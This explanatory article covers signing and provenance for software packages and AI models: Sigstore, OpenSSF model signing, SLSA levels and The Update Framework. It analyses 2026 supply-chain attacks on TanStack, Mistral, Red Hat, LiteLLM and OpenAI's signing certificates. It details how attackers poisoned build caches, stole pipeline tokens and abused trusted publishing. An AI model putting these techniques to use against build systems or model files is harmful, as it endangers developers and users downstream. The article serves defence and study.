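As adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of software and connected devices to draw up a bill of materials from 11 December 2027. Their duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities started on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The EU has since postponed parts of its AI Act, so manufacturers should check the current text of the Cyber Resilience Act for similar changes.

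The required list only has to cover a product's top-level dependencies. In the retailer's case, it could name the agent framework and leave out LiteLLM, which the framework depends on. The requirement doesn't mention weights or training data. Manufacturers must show the list to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it. A retailer that only runs a chatbot on its own website probably falls outside the Act, because it isn't selling the software as a product.

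US rules mostly concern suppliers to the federal government, and they have loosened. In January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-05, which withdrew its requirement that agencies collect a standard security attestation from software suppliers. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and may ask for a software bill of materials in its contracts. The rules for medical devices are stricter. Since 2023, makers of new devices that can connect to the internet have had to give regulators a software bill of materials.

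## How does signing protect software and models?

A bill of materials lists the model that the furniture retailer's chatbot should contain, but the retailer still has to check that the file on its server is that model. Comparing the file's hash with the published one is enough if the published hash is genuine. A digital signature lets the retailer check that the published hash is genuine, provided it knows whose key to trust.

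### How a signature works

A publisher signs a file's hash instead of the file itself, because signature algorithms work on short numbers and a model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a signature on the hash protects the whole file.

One widely used signature algorithm is RSA. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, found it in 96% of signatures on Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages. The publisher multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, publishes n and an exponent e, and keeps another exponent, d, private. For a file with hash h, the publisher calculates the signature s with the formula on the left, and anyone can check it with the one on the right:

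$$s = h^{d} \bmod n, \qquad s^{e} \bmod n = h$$

"Mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. With the primes 5 and 11, n is 55, and e = 3 and d = 27 are a working pair. If the hash is 7, the signature is 28, because 7²⁷ leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 55. A user checks the signature by calculating 28³ = 21,952, which leaves a remainder of 7, the same as the hash. If an attacker changes the file and its hash becomes 9, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires d. Anyone can split 55 into its primes and work out d, but most real keys have 2,048 or 4,096 bits, and no known method can split numbers that large on today's computers.

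### Certificates and revocation

Verifying a signature shows only that someone with a particular private key signed the file. An attacker can create a new pair of keys, sign a malicious file and publish the public key under the real publisher's name.

A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular person or company until a given date. The user's software comes with the public keys of the authorities it trusts. It uses the authority's key to check the certificate, then the key in the certificate to check the file.

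If a thief copies the private key, its owner asks the authority to revoke the certificate. The authority adds the certificate to a signed list of revoked ones, which protects only users whose software checks the list. Files that the owner signed before the theft may still be safe, but the thief can put a false date on a new signature, so users need a timestamp from an independent service to tell the owner's earlier signatures from the thief's.

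Authorities can also fail. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. That attack led to Certificate Transparency, public logs in which website owners can look for certificates they never requested. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) stress that these logs make it possible to discover a bad certificate but don't prevent an authority from issuing one.

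### Sigstore step by step

Sigstore is a signing service that combines certificates with a public log. Its developers created it after the SolarWinds attack, and it spares publishers from guarding a private key for years. A typical signing works like this:

1. The developer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the developer's identity. A build pipeline can get a similar token from the company that hosts it.
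2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the key to the identity, typically for only 10 minutes.
4. The program signs the file's hash and sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
5. Rekor records the event and returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The developer publishes the proof, certificate and signature alongside the file, and no longer needs the private key.

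The certificate's short lifetime largely removes the need for revocation. A user's software checks that the signing happened while the certificate was valid, so someone who steals the key the next day can't use it to make an acceptable signature. The original signature still passes years later because the log shows that the developer made it before the certificate expired.

Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single one, the root, is left. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is:

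$$R = H\big(H(h_1\,\|\,h_2)\ \|\ H(h_3\,\|\,h_4)\big)$$

The symbol ‖ means placing one value after another. To prove that the third entry is in the log, Rekor supplies h₄ and H(h₁‖h₂). The user's software combines these with h₃ and checks that the result equals the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so an operator can't rewrite the log undetected. In a log with a billion entries, each proof needs only about 30 hashes.

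Rekor also accepts entries from an attacker who has stolen a developer's login, because the login is genuine. These entries are public, so the developer can find them by watching the log for their own name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says that with this monitoring, a rogue insider "cannot release new models" in the company's name. I think that is too strong, since monitoring reveals the release only after the insider has signed it. The log also doesn't record how a file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a package uploaded to two registries has the same signature on both.

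The first LiteLLM attack apparently bypassed the company's pipeline. If the pipeline had signed every release, and installers had accepted only releases signed with its identity, they would have rejected the malicious ones. This kind of signing would not have helped in October, when the attacker made the official pipeline build and sign the release.

### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the publisher signs each file separately, an attacker can combine genuine files from different releases, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. Signing only the weights leaves the other files unprotected. Arif and colleagues found that this gap let their attack work through the wrapper and settings file, and that signing the whole bundle and checking the signature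 when the model runs would prevent it.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) covers all of a model's files with a single signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of the software on 4 April 2025, with developers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later use. OpenSSF published the file format as a standard in June, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

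The program first hashes every file. It can split a large file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, of 1 GB each by default, so that several processors can work at once:

$$H_{file} = H\big(H(C_1)\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,H(C_n)\big)$$

The signing program writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash, then signs it. The publisher can sign through Sigstore or with its own key or certificate. The program stores the signed manifest in a separate file, so signing works with any model format.

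### A worked example

Suppose the retailer downloads a model from a company called Oak Lab, which signs as release@oaklab.example. The model has three weight files and one configuration file. With made-up hashes, shortened to four characters, the signed manifest reads:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| weights-1 | 3f9a |
| weights-2 | b217 |
| weights-3 | 70ce |
| config | e45d |

The retailer's program checks the signature on the manifest and the signer's identity. It then hashes the four downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

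| What happened to the download | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid signature, expected signer, four matching hashes | Verification succeeds |
| Somebody changed one number in weights-2 | Its hash is now c840 instead of b217 | Verification fails with a mismatch |
| Somebody also changed the manifest to c840 | The signature no longer fits the manifest | Verification fails |
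| Somebody added a file called helper | The manifest has no such file | Verification fails, unless the retailer chose to ignore unsigned files |
| Somebody changed weights-2 and signed a new manifest as release@0aklab.example | The signature is valid, but the signer isn't the expected one | Verification fails |

Red Hat tried something similar with one of IBM's Granite models. Its staff deleted the model's configuration file and then got the error "Signature mismatch". According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the error has included details of the cause since version 1.1.0.

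Extra files are a risk because an added Python file might run when the retailer loads the model. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies OMS to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, recommends rejecting unsigned added files unless there is a documented reason to allow them.

The last row depends on the retailer supplying the right name. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), verification has no default settings, so the user must state which signer to expect. If the retailer copies that name from a fake model's page, the attacker's signature will pass. IBM gives the expected signer's address on its own documentation site. NVIDIA's users download its certificate from the same catalogue service as the models, so a careful customer would keep an earlier copy and compare it with the new one.

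The program that verifies signatures can also have bugs. Version 1.0 of the command-line tool could report that verification had passed when it had failed, so an automated pipeline relying on that result would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### Provenance attestations and SLSA

A signature shows who approved a file, but not how it was built. A provenance attestation adds a signed record of the build. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) says this record includes the builder's identity, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of dependencies. A user can then reject any copy of LiteLLM, for instance, that GitHub's build service didn't build from the project's own repository. Someone who steals a publishing token and uploads a file from a laptop can't produce that attestation.

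SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules that grades how hard such a record is to forge. Its current build levels are:

| Level | What the publisher must do | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | – |
| 1 | Provide a record of how it built the release | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | Build on a hosted service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the release or the record after the build |
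| 3 | Use a service that isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Forgery by someone who controls another build or the project's own build script |

Older documents also mention a fourth SLSA level. It comes from the 2021 scheme described in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, and it required review by two people and a hermetic build, which can use only inputs declared in advance. Version 1.0 of SLSA dropped that level in 2023, and a later version moved code review into a separate set of levels for source code.

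Even level 3 doesn't require the source code or dependencies to be harmless. If a pipeline runs a poisoned dependency, as many did with the altered Trivy scanner, the dependency can change the release during the build. The build service's record of where and how it built the file will still be accurate, even though the file is malicious.

Publishers can sign similar statements about models. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes the options in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). A publisher can state that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, or that it reached a certain score on a test. Customers decide whose statements to believe, and if a statement proves false, they know who signed it and can stop trusting them. But customers still have to trust the publisher's signed statements about training data unless somebody can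 check them.

CoSAI describes three stages of adoption. An organisation first signs the finished model. It then links the signatures of related models, so that customers can trace a fine-tuned model back to its parent. Today's optional "base model" labels don't reliably provide that link. Finally, the organisation adds detailed statements that software can check against company rules, for example by refusing any model trained on an unapproved dataset.

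### The Update Framework

An old release's signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the release. LiteLLM 1.82.6, for example, is genuine but lets attackers insert database commands. An attacker who controls a download server could keep offering it as the newest version, and it would pass an ordinary signature check.

The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software update systems, prevents this by signing the list of releases as well as the files. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

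| Role | What it signs | Usual place for its keys | Usual lifetime of its signed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role | Offline, with several people | Months to a year or more |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of releases | Offline or closely guarded | Months |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current target lists | An online server | Days or weeks |
| Timestamp | The hash of the newest snapshot | An online server | About a day |

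Suppose the retailer's installer last received snapshot 41. If an attacker offers snapshot 38, the installer rejects it because the number is lower. The attacker could instead keep sending snapshot 41 after the project has moved to 42, but this works only until the last timestamp expires. If timestamps last 24 hours, the attacker can hide an update for at most a day before the installer reports an error.

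Using separate keys limits the damage from a break-in. An attacker who takes over the online server gets the timestamp and snapshot keys, and can use them to make old releases look current for longer. But adding a malicious release requires the targets key, which is kept elsewhere.

The most important changes need several signatures. A project might give root keys to five people and require three of them to approve any change to the list of keys. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least three is:

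$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.05)^{k}(0.95)^{5-k} \approx 0.0012$$

If a project requires signatures from three of its five keys, and each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that an attacker gets enough keys to sign is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The project can also lose two keys and still make changes. The benefit shrinks if the keys are in the same office or on similar laptops, because one attack could then reach several.

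Because of expiry dates, operators must keep renewing the timestamp, or updates stop for everyone. Sigstore uses TUF to deliver the public keys that users need to check its certificates and log. Red Hat's *Release Notes* describe a command that does this for the company's version of Sigstore.

CoSAI writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a model hub altering a model, which is right as long as customers check the signature. But OMS has no equivalent of TUF's expiry dates, so a dishonest hub could still serve an older signed model that the developer has withdrawn.

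### The case for signing models, and its cost

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that technical measures can't prevent many attacks on models, because those attacks depend on malware or on deceiving people. Signing instead makes tampering visible to anyone who checks. They point to weaknesses that signing would address, such as the 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens that researchers found in 2023. Some of these tokens could have let an attacker upload models under another organisation's name.

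They also consider the objections that other problems are more urgent, that the tools change too quickly, and that any workable solution would cost too much. They answer the cost objection convincingly by measuring how long it took to hash and sign some of the largest open models of the time on a computer with 128 virtual processors.

| Model | Size | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
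| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 2 minutes 48 seconds |
| Falcon 180B | 334 GB | 4 minutes 27 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes 21 seconds |

Hashing takes up nearly all of the time for the large models, and signing adds about half a second. The time jumps once a model is too big for the computer's 240 GB of memory, because the disk then limits the speed. Even 32 minutes is trivial compared with the time it takes to train a model of that size.

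Checking takes more time in total because it happens repeatedly. A company that runs a chatbot on many machines may download the model again each time it adds a machine. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that hashing a model after the download added up to 53% to the delivery time, while hashing it during the download added less than 0.1%. The added time therefore depends mostly on when engineers run the check. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

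### Who signs?

Schorlemmer and colleagues measured signing in four registries in 2023. They counted only packages with at least five versions.

| Registry | Files or changes signed | Signatures that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.1% | 23.9% |

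Maven Central is the only one of the four that requires signatures, but only about 71% of all its files had a valid signature. The most common problem was an expired, missing or invalid public key. On PyPI, 18.5% of signatures came from keys that their owners had since revoked. Docker Hub's perfect score is partly due to its signing tool, which doesn't let publishers upload an invalid signature.

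The figures for PyPI and Hugging Face cover older signing methods that made publishers manage their own keys. PyPI withdrew its method in May 2023 and now accepts attestations made with Sigstore. Sigstore has also announced provenance systems for npm and for Homebrew, a package manager used mainly on Macs. These changes make the 2023 percentages a poor guide to software signing in 2026.

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company adopting model signing. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs Granite models, but its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. Google's model hub, Kaggle, has tested a system that automatically signs models as people upload them, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

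Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files the developer signed. The developer's signature doesn't match the copy, which usually comes from somebody else. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that doesn't show that they made it honestly from the original. An outsider could check by repeating the quantization and comparing the hashes.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked for the information needed to do this in 198 of the most downloaded repositories that use GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. None had all of it, because every repository lacked details of the build environment, such as the compiler and its rounding settings, which can change the resulting file.

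In a trial with four repositories, researchers could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files in the format they targeted from the published information alone. When they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe for each table of weights, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly. Publishers could record both details, so the problem looks fixable. A match would rule out tampering during quantization, but not a backdoor already in the original weights.

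### Who verifies?

A signature protects only people who check it. There is much less data on checking than on signing, but the available evidence suggests that few people check signatures on models. The common loading code that Nguyen and colleagues examined did not check them, and Kliukovkin reports that checking signatures when a model is deployed is still a manual task.

NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums (hashes) automatically, but users have to do more work to check the signature separately. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the user has to find the model's profile and version, download the model, signature and certificate, and then run the checking program. An attacker who could replace both the files and their expected checksums would be caught only if the user took these extra steps.

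CoSAI recommends that hubs check signatures when publishers upload models, and that customers check them again just before loading a model. The second check can detect changes made to the file after the download. Kliukovkin notes that another program sharing the same storage could still alter the model after that check and before the model is used.

### What stops developers from signing?

Earlier studies, going back to 1999, focused on how difficult signing was to use. People without training in cryptography struggled with both the software and the idea of public and private keys. Experts also had trouble, mainly with managing keys over many years and helping users find them. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* cites more recent studies in which developers' decisions about signing depended strongly on whether it fitted into their existing work.

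Schorlemmer and colleagues found that a registry's rules mattered more than publicity about attacks. Signing was almost universal where the registry required it, and it declined on PyPI after the registry made it less prominent. They saw no effect from SolarWinds, other well-known attacks or new government standards. The four registries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the rules caused the difference, but developers' attitudes alone can't easily explain the gap between 97.1% and 1.0%.

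They also found that the first signature is the hardest, since maintainers who signed once tended to continue. Automatic signing, as in Kaggle's test, removes that obstacle, but it uses the uploader's account as the signer's identity, so an attacker who takes over the account would also get a valid signature. Signing at the end of training, before the upload, avoids this weakness but takes more work for the developer.

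## What does a valid signature fail to show?

An attacker who takes over a publisher's account or build pipeline can make a signature that passes every check. Critics of signing argue more generally that a signature shows a file's origin (which person or pipeline signed it) and its integrity (nobody has changed it since), but not whether the publisher meant to release the file or whether someone tampered with it before it was signed.

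Adventures in Nodeland, a blog on JavaScript development, applies this argument to npm's version of trusted publishing, the system of short-lived publishing tokens that LiteLLM adopted on PyPI. The blog objects that npm checks who published a package but not whether that person meant to, and calls the promise of safety "a risky illusion". npm's *Generating provenance statements* concedes part of this, warning that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". Provenance gives developers a verified link to the source code and build instructions, which they still have to audit.

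### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript packages for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, with valid provenance attestations. In *Postmortem*, TanStack's own account, Linsley (2026) traces the attack to three known weaknesses, none of which would have been enough alone.

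The first weakness let an outsider run code in TanStack's build system. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project on GitHub, and GitHub Actions can test the proposal automatically. A maintainer must normally approve a newcomer's proposal before the tests run. Jobs started by a trigger called pull_request_target skip that approval and run with the project's own permissions. The trigger is safe for simple jobs such as labelling proposals, but TanStack used it for a job that built the proposed code to measure its size. The attacker submitted a proposal, and the job ran the attacker's code.

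The job's author had seen part of the danger and given the job read-only permissions. But those permissions didn't cover the cache, a store of downloaded packages that GitHub Actions keeps to speed up later jobs. TanStack's release workflow (the automated job that builds and publishes its packages) used the same cache. The attacker's code saved altered files there under the label the release workflow would look up. The attacker then removed all the edits from the proposal and closed it 42 minutes after opening it. No maintainer had approved or merged anything.

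Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged a harmless fix from another contributor, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files, and the attacker's code ran during the tests. Because the workflow had permission to publish, its machine could obtain an identity token that npm would accept. The attacker's code read this token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the malicious packages were already on npm. A second harmless merge started the workflow again and led to the second batch of malicious packages.

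Installing one of these packages ran a worm that stole the victim's cloud, GitHub and npm credentials and republished other packages the victim maintained. According to SLSA (2026), the project that defines the SLSA levels, the worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack couldn't delete most of the releases itself, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove packages that other packages depend on, and waiting for npm's staff added hours. Linsley also admits to some luck, because the attacker's code broke the tests, which made the attack easier to notice. A more careful attacker might have gone undetected for hours longer.

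### Which SLSA level did the packages reach?

TanStack's attestations listed the correct repository, release workflow and branch. Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported that the packages had valid attestations at SLSA build level 3, and several other reports said the same.

The SLSA project disagrees because it rates npm's built-in provenance at level 2, though it accepts that the attestations were valid. Level 3 adds isolation requirements, including a ban on one build planting files in a cache that another build uses. The TanStack attack depended on doing that.

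The way npm creates its attestations supports SLSA's rating. According to GitHub's *Details on npm provenance*, npm checks that the build ran on a cloud-hosted machine and came from a public repository, and that the package's hash matches the signed statement. But npm's program writes that statement inside the build, where other code can falsify parts of it. npm compares the statement with the signing certificate, whose details the build can't change. None of these checks could have exposed the TanStack attack, because the details were correct.

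Engineer in Tokyo's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations* rates a separate GitHub feature at SLSA level 2 for a similar reason. The signing key is on the same virtual machine as the project's build steps, so a malicious step might reach it. npm's guide to provenance doesn't claim any SLSA level. A valid attestation can come from a service that doesn't isolate its builds, so a customer who wants level 3 has to check how the build service works.

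### The malicious Mistral release

The worm next reached Mistral, a French company that develops language models and publishes packages for connecting to them. Mistral (2026) traced its malicious releases to an infected developer's device and found no impact on its wider infrastructure. The npm releases were harmless in practice because they tried to run a file that didn't exist. But on Linux machines, the PyPI release, mistralai 2.4.6, started a credential-stealing program whenever an application loaded the package. That release was available for roughly three hours on the night of 11–12 May.

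According to GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026), Mistral's repository contained no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6. The upload bypassed the normal pipeline, which used Trusted Publishing, and almost certainly had no attestation from it. An installer that required an attestation from a project's normal pipeline would therefore have refused the upload, but it would have accepted all 84 TanStack releases.

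Few companies could require attestations for every package they install. In the sample output that npm publishes for its checking command, only 74 of 1,267 packages have verified attestations. A more practical rule is to require them only for packages whose earlier releases had them. GitHub's *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub* notes that when a package stops using trusted publishing, researchers already treat that as a possible sign of stolen credentials.

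### The Red Hat packages

On 1 June, attackers published malicious versions of 32 packages in Red Hat's official npm collection (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*). These releases also had valid provenance. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attackers used a maintainer's GitHub account to create temporary branches (separate lines of development within a repository). Each branch contained a fake release workflow with the same filename as the real one.

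npm checked the organisation, repository and filename, but not the branch. Red Hat required review for changes to its main branch, and that rule worked, but the attackers never needed to change the main branch. One malicious release came from a branch that existed for about a second. The attestation recorded the branch's name correctly, and the public log still has it even though npm has removed the package.

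A customer who accepted only attestations from the main branch would have rejected that release. Red Hat could also have used an optional GitHub setting to restrict publishing to a protected branch. Boost inferred from the attackers' success that Red Hat hadn't used it, but hadn't seen the configuration. How the attackers got into the maintainer's account is also unconfirmed.

In September, valid provenance again failed to protect users. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that the security company CloudSEK had linked the GHAPPIER campaign to a compromised npm package with a valid attestation. The table compares these cases with Axios (a popular JavaScript package) and the two LiteLLM attacks.

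| Malicious release in 2026 | How the attacker published it | Attestation or signature | Would checking it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March | Uploaded it directly to PyPI | Apparently none from the pipeline | Yes, if LiteLLM had already been signing every release |
| Axios 1.14.1, March | Took over a lead maintainer's npm account | Unclear | Yes, if earlier releases had one and this one didn't |
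| 84 TanStack releases, May | Used the release pipeline's own token | Valid | No |
| mistralai 2.4.6, May | Bypassed the pipeline | Almost certainly none | Yes |
| Red Hat packages, June | Ran a fake workflow on temporary branches | Valid | Only if the customer also checked the branch |
| GHAPPIER package, September | Abused npm's trusted publishing | Valid | Not by checking only that it was valid |
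| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October | Took over the official pipeline | Valid | No |

A malicious package can carry a valid attestation, as the critics say, but "illusion" overstates the problem. Checking attestations would have stopped the Mistral release, and checking them more carefully would have stopped the Red Hat ones. The TanStack and October LiteLLM attacks are harder to stop this way because the attestation or signature came from the expected pipeline.

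### OpenAI's signing certificates

Macs rely on an older form of signing, in which a developer holds a certificate for months or years. A thief who copies the certificate's private key therefore has a long time to misuse it, a risk OpenAI faced twice in six weeks.

In late March, attackers took over the npm account of a lead maintainer of Axios, which web applications use to send requests to servers. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that Axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week. On 31 March, an OpenAI workflow that signed Mac apps downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1, a malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the workflow had access to the certificate used to sign ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas.

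OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't stolen the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. It found no misuse and no unauthorised changes to its published apps. It replaced the certificate anyway, because an attacker who had stolen it could sign a fake ChatGPT app. Replacing it was a minor inconvenience by comparison, since users only had to update their apps.

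Revoking the old certificate was more disruptive because macOS would then block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps signed with it. OpenAI therefore announced the problem on 10 April but delayed revocation until 8 May to give users time to update. In the meantime, it relied on notarization, Apple's automated check of apps from outside its store. OpenAI had blocked new notarizations with the old certificate, so macOS would by default refuse to open a fake app newly signed with it. Users could still override this default, and OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

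In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a user who had apparently missed OpenAI's statement about Axios complained that the Codex app had ended up in the bin. An Apple support engineer replied with a link to it.

OpenAI blamed a configuration error in the workflow, which specified a component by a movable tag instead of a fixed hash and set no minimum age for new packages. OpenAI then began introducing stricter settings in stages, but the TanStack attack came before it had finished.

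Three days after the planned revocation, malicious TanStack packages reached two OpenAI employees' devices, which didn't yet have the new settings. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware got into some of the company's internal code repositories and stole a limited number of credentials. Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products. The company again found no malicious software signed in its name, but it still replaced its certificates for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. It scheduled the old Mac certificate to be revoked on 12 June, so Mac users had to update a second time.

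Replacing credentials can be worthwhile even without proof of theft, because leaving one in place can lead to serious harm. Grafana Labs, another company hit by the TanStack attack, missed a credential in its first round of replacements and later faced a ransom incident. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found no evidence of tampering with the software Grafana delivers to users.

### Repository names that change hands

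npm's trusted publishing also had a flaw in how it identified repositories. Bloom Security, which called the flaw SlugFest, found that npm tied its trust to a repository's name instead of its permanent identification number. If a project abandoned its name on GitHub, a stranger could claim that name and publish malicious versions of the project's package without stealing any credentials. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reported that this left more than 1,500 packages open to takeover.

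Those packages had more than 10 million downloads in total, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). Bloom also said it had blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of them. That shows the packages were still in use, but it isn't evidence that an attacker had taken one over.

The weakness resembles the one in Hugging Face's abandoned account names, but here the attacker could also have obtained a valid attestation. npm creates attestations automatically for packages that use trusted publishing, and the attestation would have named the repository that customers expected. npm could have told the two repositories apart, because GitHub's identity tokens include the repository's permanent number as well as its name.

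GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw. A link between a package and a repository now expires after 48 hours if npm hasn't validated it, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

### Isolating the build

Defenders reply that the attacks exploited weak build systems, which projects can fix. A build service that met level 3 would have kept the attacker's files out of TanStack's release workflow, because an outsider's job couldn't have written to the cache that the workflow used.

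GitHub has since added some of this protection. Its *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* describes changes from June 2026 that stop less trusted jobs from altering the shared cache. Another change makes the standard component for fetching a project's code refuse outsiders' code in commonly abused situations, unless the project opts out. These changes address a frequent problem. The type of trigger that TanStack misused tied for the most common root cause in *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025), with five cases.

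Isolation would have done little to protect Red Hat, because the attackers supplied their own workflow. An isolated service would have followed it and recorded the result accurately. Isolation would also have made no difference to the Mistral release, which never went through the company's pipeline. On GitHub, projects currently reach level 3 by using a shared workflow that someone else maintains, so customers have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

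### Keeping keys away from other people's code

A project can build its software on one machine and sign it on another. SLSA (2023) announced a tool that did this for npm packages three years before the TanStack attack. If TanStack had kept its publishing token on a separate machine that didn't load the shared cache, the code running in its tests couldn't have stolen the token, and the failed tests would have stopped the release. An attacker who didn't break the tests could still have altered the package before it reached the signing machine, which would have signed it as usual.

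OpenAI would have benefited most clearly from this separation. If it had signed its apps on a machine that ran no third-party packages, the malicious Axios release could not have reached the certificate, and OpenAI would have had no reason to replace it. The company would still have needed to check its apps, since Axios could have altered them during the build. In May, the certificates were at risk because they were in code repositories that employees' laptops could access. Keeping them in a separate signing service would probably have spared users the second update.

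### Approval by a second person

Reviewing the source code would not have stopped the TanStack release. The maintainers merged harmless changes, and the attacker withdrew the malicious proposal before anyone reviewed it. An earlier review of the workflow file might have caught the dangerous trigger, which GitHub had warned about for years. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has now removed the trigger.

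Requiring approval before publication would have been more useful. Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, which holds a new release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. The TanStack attacker had the pipeline's token but, as far as anyone knows, no maintainer's second factor. A maintainer who had just merged a small fix would have seen requests to publish 42 packages after a failed workflow. Boost Security believes staged publishing would also have stopped the Red Hat attack.

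The approval feature is optional, and the person who approves a release can be the same person who prepared it. An attacker could also tamper with a release that the maintainer already expects, so the approval request would look normal. Requiring two people helps only if an attacker can't impersonate both, and the attacker who published LiteLLM 1.107.0 had two engineers' tokens.

### Attestations about source code

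Version 1.2 of SLSA includes rules for attestations about source code, which record whether a branch was protected, whether the required reviews took place and who was involved. A customer can require these as well as the build attestation, so that a package must come from both reviewed code and the right pipeline.

Such a rule would have caught the Red Hat releases, because nobody had reviewed the attackers' temporary branches. It would probably have accepted the TanStack releases, because the source code had gone through the normal process and the malicious code came from the cache.

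Independent rebuilding would have revealed the difference between TanStack's source code and its packages. An outside organisation builds the same source on its own machines and publishes the result. A clean rebuild would not have used TanStack's cache, so it would not have contained the malware. Customers can install the rebuilt package, or compare it with the original if the project has made its builds reproducible (the same source always gives exactly the same file). Rebuilding takes time, though, so it doesn't protect customers who install a release before the comparison is ready. It also can't detect malicious code already in the source.

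### Watching for unexpected releases

A project can also check whether its releases match what its pipeline did. Both TanStack workflow runs failed, yet packages from both appeared on npm. Standard tools for verifying SLSA attestations don't check whether a run succeeded, so they would have missed the mismatch.

The first run ended eight seconds after its packages appeared, and the second batch followed about five and a half minutes later. Automatically suspending publishing after such a mismatch could have prevented the second batch, half of the 84 releases. An alert alone would probably have shortened the exposure by less than the hours SLSA suggests, because outside researchers reported the attack within about half an hour and TanStack then had to wait for npm to remove the packages.

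## Can anyone show that a finished model is free of backdoors?

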